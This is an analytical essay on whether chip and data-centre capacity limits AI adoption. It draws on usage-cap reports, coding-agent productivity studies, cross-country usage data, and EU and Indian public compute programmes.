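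Usage limits have also affected customers. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the industry, reports that OpenAI brought back a five-hour usage cap for some subscribers after dropping it earlier in the summer. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

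A lack of chips doesn't explain all of these limits. The survey included the allowances in customers' plans, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee has to cap its heaviest users even if it has spare chips. Still, the difference between Claude and Gemini is consistent with a chip shortage, since Google owns a large stock of AI chips and Anthropic has to rent most of what it uses.

Research and customers also compete for the same chips. In late 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, was looking to rent chips to run the company's Grok model, so that SpaceX could use its own Colossus 2 data centre for training, apart from the capacity it had rented to others. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for capacity from December, and Google was already paying $920 million. If SpaceX finds the chips it wants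 for Grok, the immediate result will be more training but no increase in the number of people using AI.

By the end of November the shortage was easing. Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% that month, the first monthly fall for most contracts, and SpaceX cut its price for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. 华尔街见闻 attributes the fall to new supply and doesn't think demand has weakened. But brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say some start-ups rented too many servers, so demand may have softened in places.

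Musk said that rental prices were falling only for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and were rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, the remaining shortage probably affects training more than adoption, because a large training run needs many thousands of chips working closely together, while a company can serve many customers from small clusters.

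### Heavy users and everyone else

AI got cheaper for customers during the shortage. Between late August and late November, the rent for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. Better models and software can reduce the chip-hours needed for each token, so AI prices don't simply follow chip prices.

An extra data centre would probably do little for the 47% of American employees who use AI at work less than a few times a year, if at all. They can already try a chatbot for free. About half of employees told Gallup that their employer had introduced AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for using them.

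Computing capacity matters much more to people who already depend on AI. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of running costs. Respondents at the organisations that had profited most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say costs limited their use of coding agents.

Heavy users also get most of the benefit. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. Usage limits may therefore cause an economic loss out of proportion to the number of people they affect. But the workers estimated their own time savings, which people often misjudge.

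### A company that did not ration AI

One software company gave its programmers AI coding tools with no limit on the number of users or tokens, so it is a good place to look for obstacles other than computing capacity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

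The company met the target, but it took ten months. The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Only about 12% of that gain came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

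Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the most productive may have used them more. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the usual level, although He and colleagues think these methods understate gains that grow over time.

Old code was one obstacle, as AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones. Review was another, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as much to check. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% afterwards, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Reassuringly, the company didn't have to reverse more changes than before, but reversals wouldn't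 reveal code that works now and will be hard to maintain later.

These delays happened at a company where nobody had to wait for AI. But as its developers learned to use it, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. If ten million programmers spent as much, they would spend about $103 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. Capacity may therefore matter little when a company starts using AI but a great deal once its staff know how to use it. Using AI to review code also replaces some human work with inference, which increases demand for chips.

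### From code to finished software

Developers can open more pull requests without producing more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with records of who had used AI tools, and matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group included people whose AI use wasn't recorded.

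They looked at tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all of them, output at each stage rose by these factors:

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
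| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps grew in several of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With equal weights on the two, the combined output would rise by 21% if the AI's output doubled, and by 26% if the AI's output grew 100-fold. A data centre that only let programmers generate more code would therefore add very little. The gain would be larger if better models could also test and review the code, which agents have begun to do.

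The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be where coding agents help most. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with these agents. Another limitation is that developers weren't assigned to use AI at random, although the matching and a comparison with earlier experiments make the results more credible.

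### Skills, data and reorganisation

Outside software, companies often have to change how they work before AI saves them much, as factory owners did with electric motors. Almost three-quarters of the organisations that profited most from AI told McKinsey that they had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. The organisations that profited most were also more likely to have organised their data so that AI systems could find and connect it. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, writes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change."

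McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, and its group of successful organisations has only 92 respondents. A profitable, well-run company may also find it easier to redesign its work and to benefit from AI. But other surveys point the same way. Gallup found that among employees whose organisations have adopted AI, those with a manager who actively supports it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that companies that consider AI and decide against it most often cite a lack of expertise.

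Chips still matter to these companies. A redesigned process that sends every invoice or insurance claim through a model may need far more inference than a few employees with chatbots, but someone has to redesign the process first.

### Whether AI use follows data centres

According to Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, the countries with the most data centres do not use AI the most, which suggests that local capacity is not the main limit on adoption. The company estimated that the United States and China had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2025. But only about 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of that year, which put the country 24th. The share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 46% in Norway.

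South Korea had one of the fastest rises in AI adoption. Microsoft attributed this to government policy, consumer features that became popular there, and models that had become better at Korean. Only the improvement in models depends much on computing power, and companies could train those models anywhere.

Microsoft estimates AI use from its own data and then adjusts for the devices and internet access in each country, so small differences between countries mean little. The Anthropic Economic Index instead divides a country's share of the world's Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6. A country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use, so one twice as rich would have about 62% higher use. The index covers only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

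Rich countries have more data centres, but they also have more office workers and better internet connections, so even a strong correlation between data centres and AI use across countries wouldn't show that one caused the other. A better study would follow similar places before and after a data centre opened nearby.

Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019) studied the arrival of undersea internet cables in Africa and found that employment rose in places that could connect to them, compared with places that couldn't. Infrastructure can therefore make a large difference where people lacked good access, but these cables connected people to computers elsewhere. For many poor countries, cables and reliable electricity may do more for AI use than a local data centre would.

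### When location matters

Most office work can be done with a model hosted in another country. Some factory machines need quicker answers, but even they don't need a data centre in the same city. An opinion article in Social Europe cites figures showing that the average European data centre planned for 2026–28 is 175 kilometres from a major city, up from 46 kilometres for those completed in 2022–25. A signal can travel 175 kilometres of fibre and back in less than two thousandths of a second.

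Law is often a better reason to keep data nearby. European rules restrict sending personal data abroad without suitable protection, and a hospital or defence ministry may need to know who can access its records. For such users, a lack of suitable local capacity could prevent adoption. The company that runs the data centre also matters, because a foreign company may have to obey its own government.

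A foreign government can also cut off access. Chinese AI companies used data centres in Southeast Asia to access advanced chips they didn't have at home, until new American rules stopped them in late 2026. 华尔街见闻 reports that, as a result, about 300 megawatts of capacity previously rented to overseas customers needed new tenants.

Reliability is a weaker argument for a single local data centre. A fire or power cut can shut down any data centre, and a large foreign provider with several sites may recover faster. A hospital that can't tolerate interruptions needs a second provider or a smaller model it can run itself.

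### What public programmes buy

The European Union is setting up 19 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with training and technical advice. Social Europe puts Europe's total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at €10 billion for 2021–27. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with as much as €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors.

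Small companies can apply for free time on the AI Factories' machines, which is most useful to start-ups that want to train or adapt a model. A furniture maker that wants AI to answer customers' emails can buy that service from an existing provider, and would probably get more from the AI Factories' advice than from their machines.

According to Eurostat, the share of EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Most of the new machines were not yet in place, so the AI Factories can't explain much of that increase. The share in 2025 ranged from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania, so a programme that helps companies in countries with low adoption could still do a lot.

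By contrast, the IndiaAI Mission relies mostly on private companies' data centres. The Indian government approved the mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. It signs up companies that own chips and pays part of the rent for approved users. By late 2025 it had made about 38,000 chips available at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, far below the rents that American companies were paying a year later.

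One of the largest allocations, 4,096 Nvidia H100s, went to Sarvam, a company building language models for India. A good model in Indian languages could help many people use AI, much as models' improved Korean seems to have done in South Korea. But that benefit would come from training a new model, and only if people then used it. The mission also pays for datasets and training courses, which may matter more to an ordinary company.

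Both programmes can easily count chips, users and hours of computing time. These figures measure demand, and demand is unsurprising when compute is free or very cheap. To find out whether subsidised compute speeds up adoption, a government could randomly assign small companies to receive credit for inference, ten days with an engineer, or both. A year later it could check which companies still used AI and whether they produced more. If the engineer made a large difference and the credit made almost none, the money for the next gigafactory might be better spent on technical colleges.
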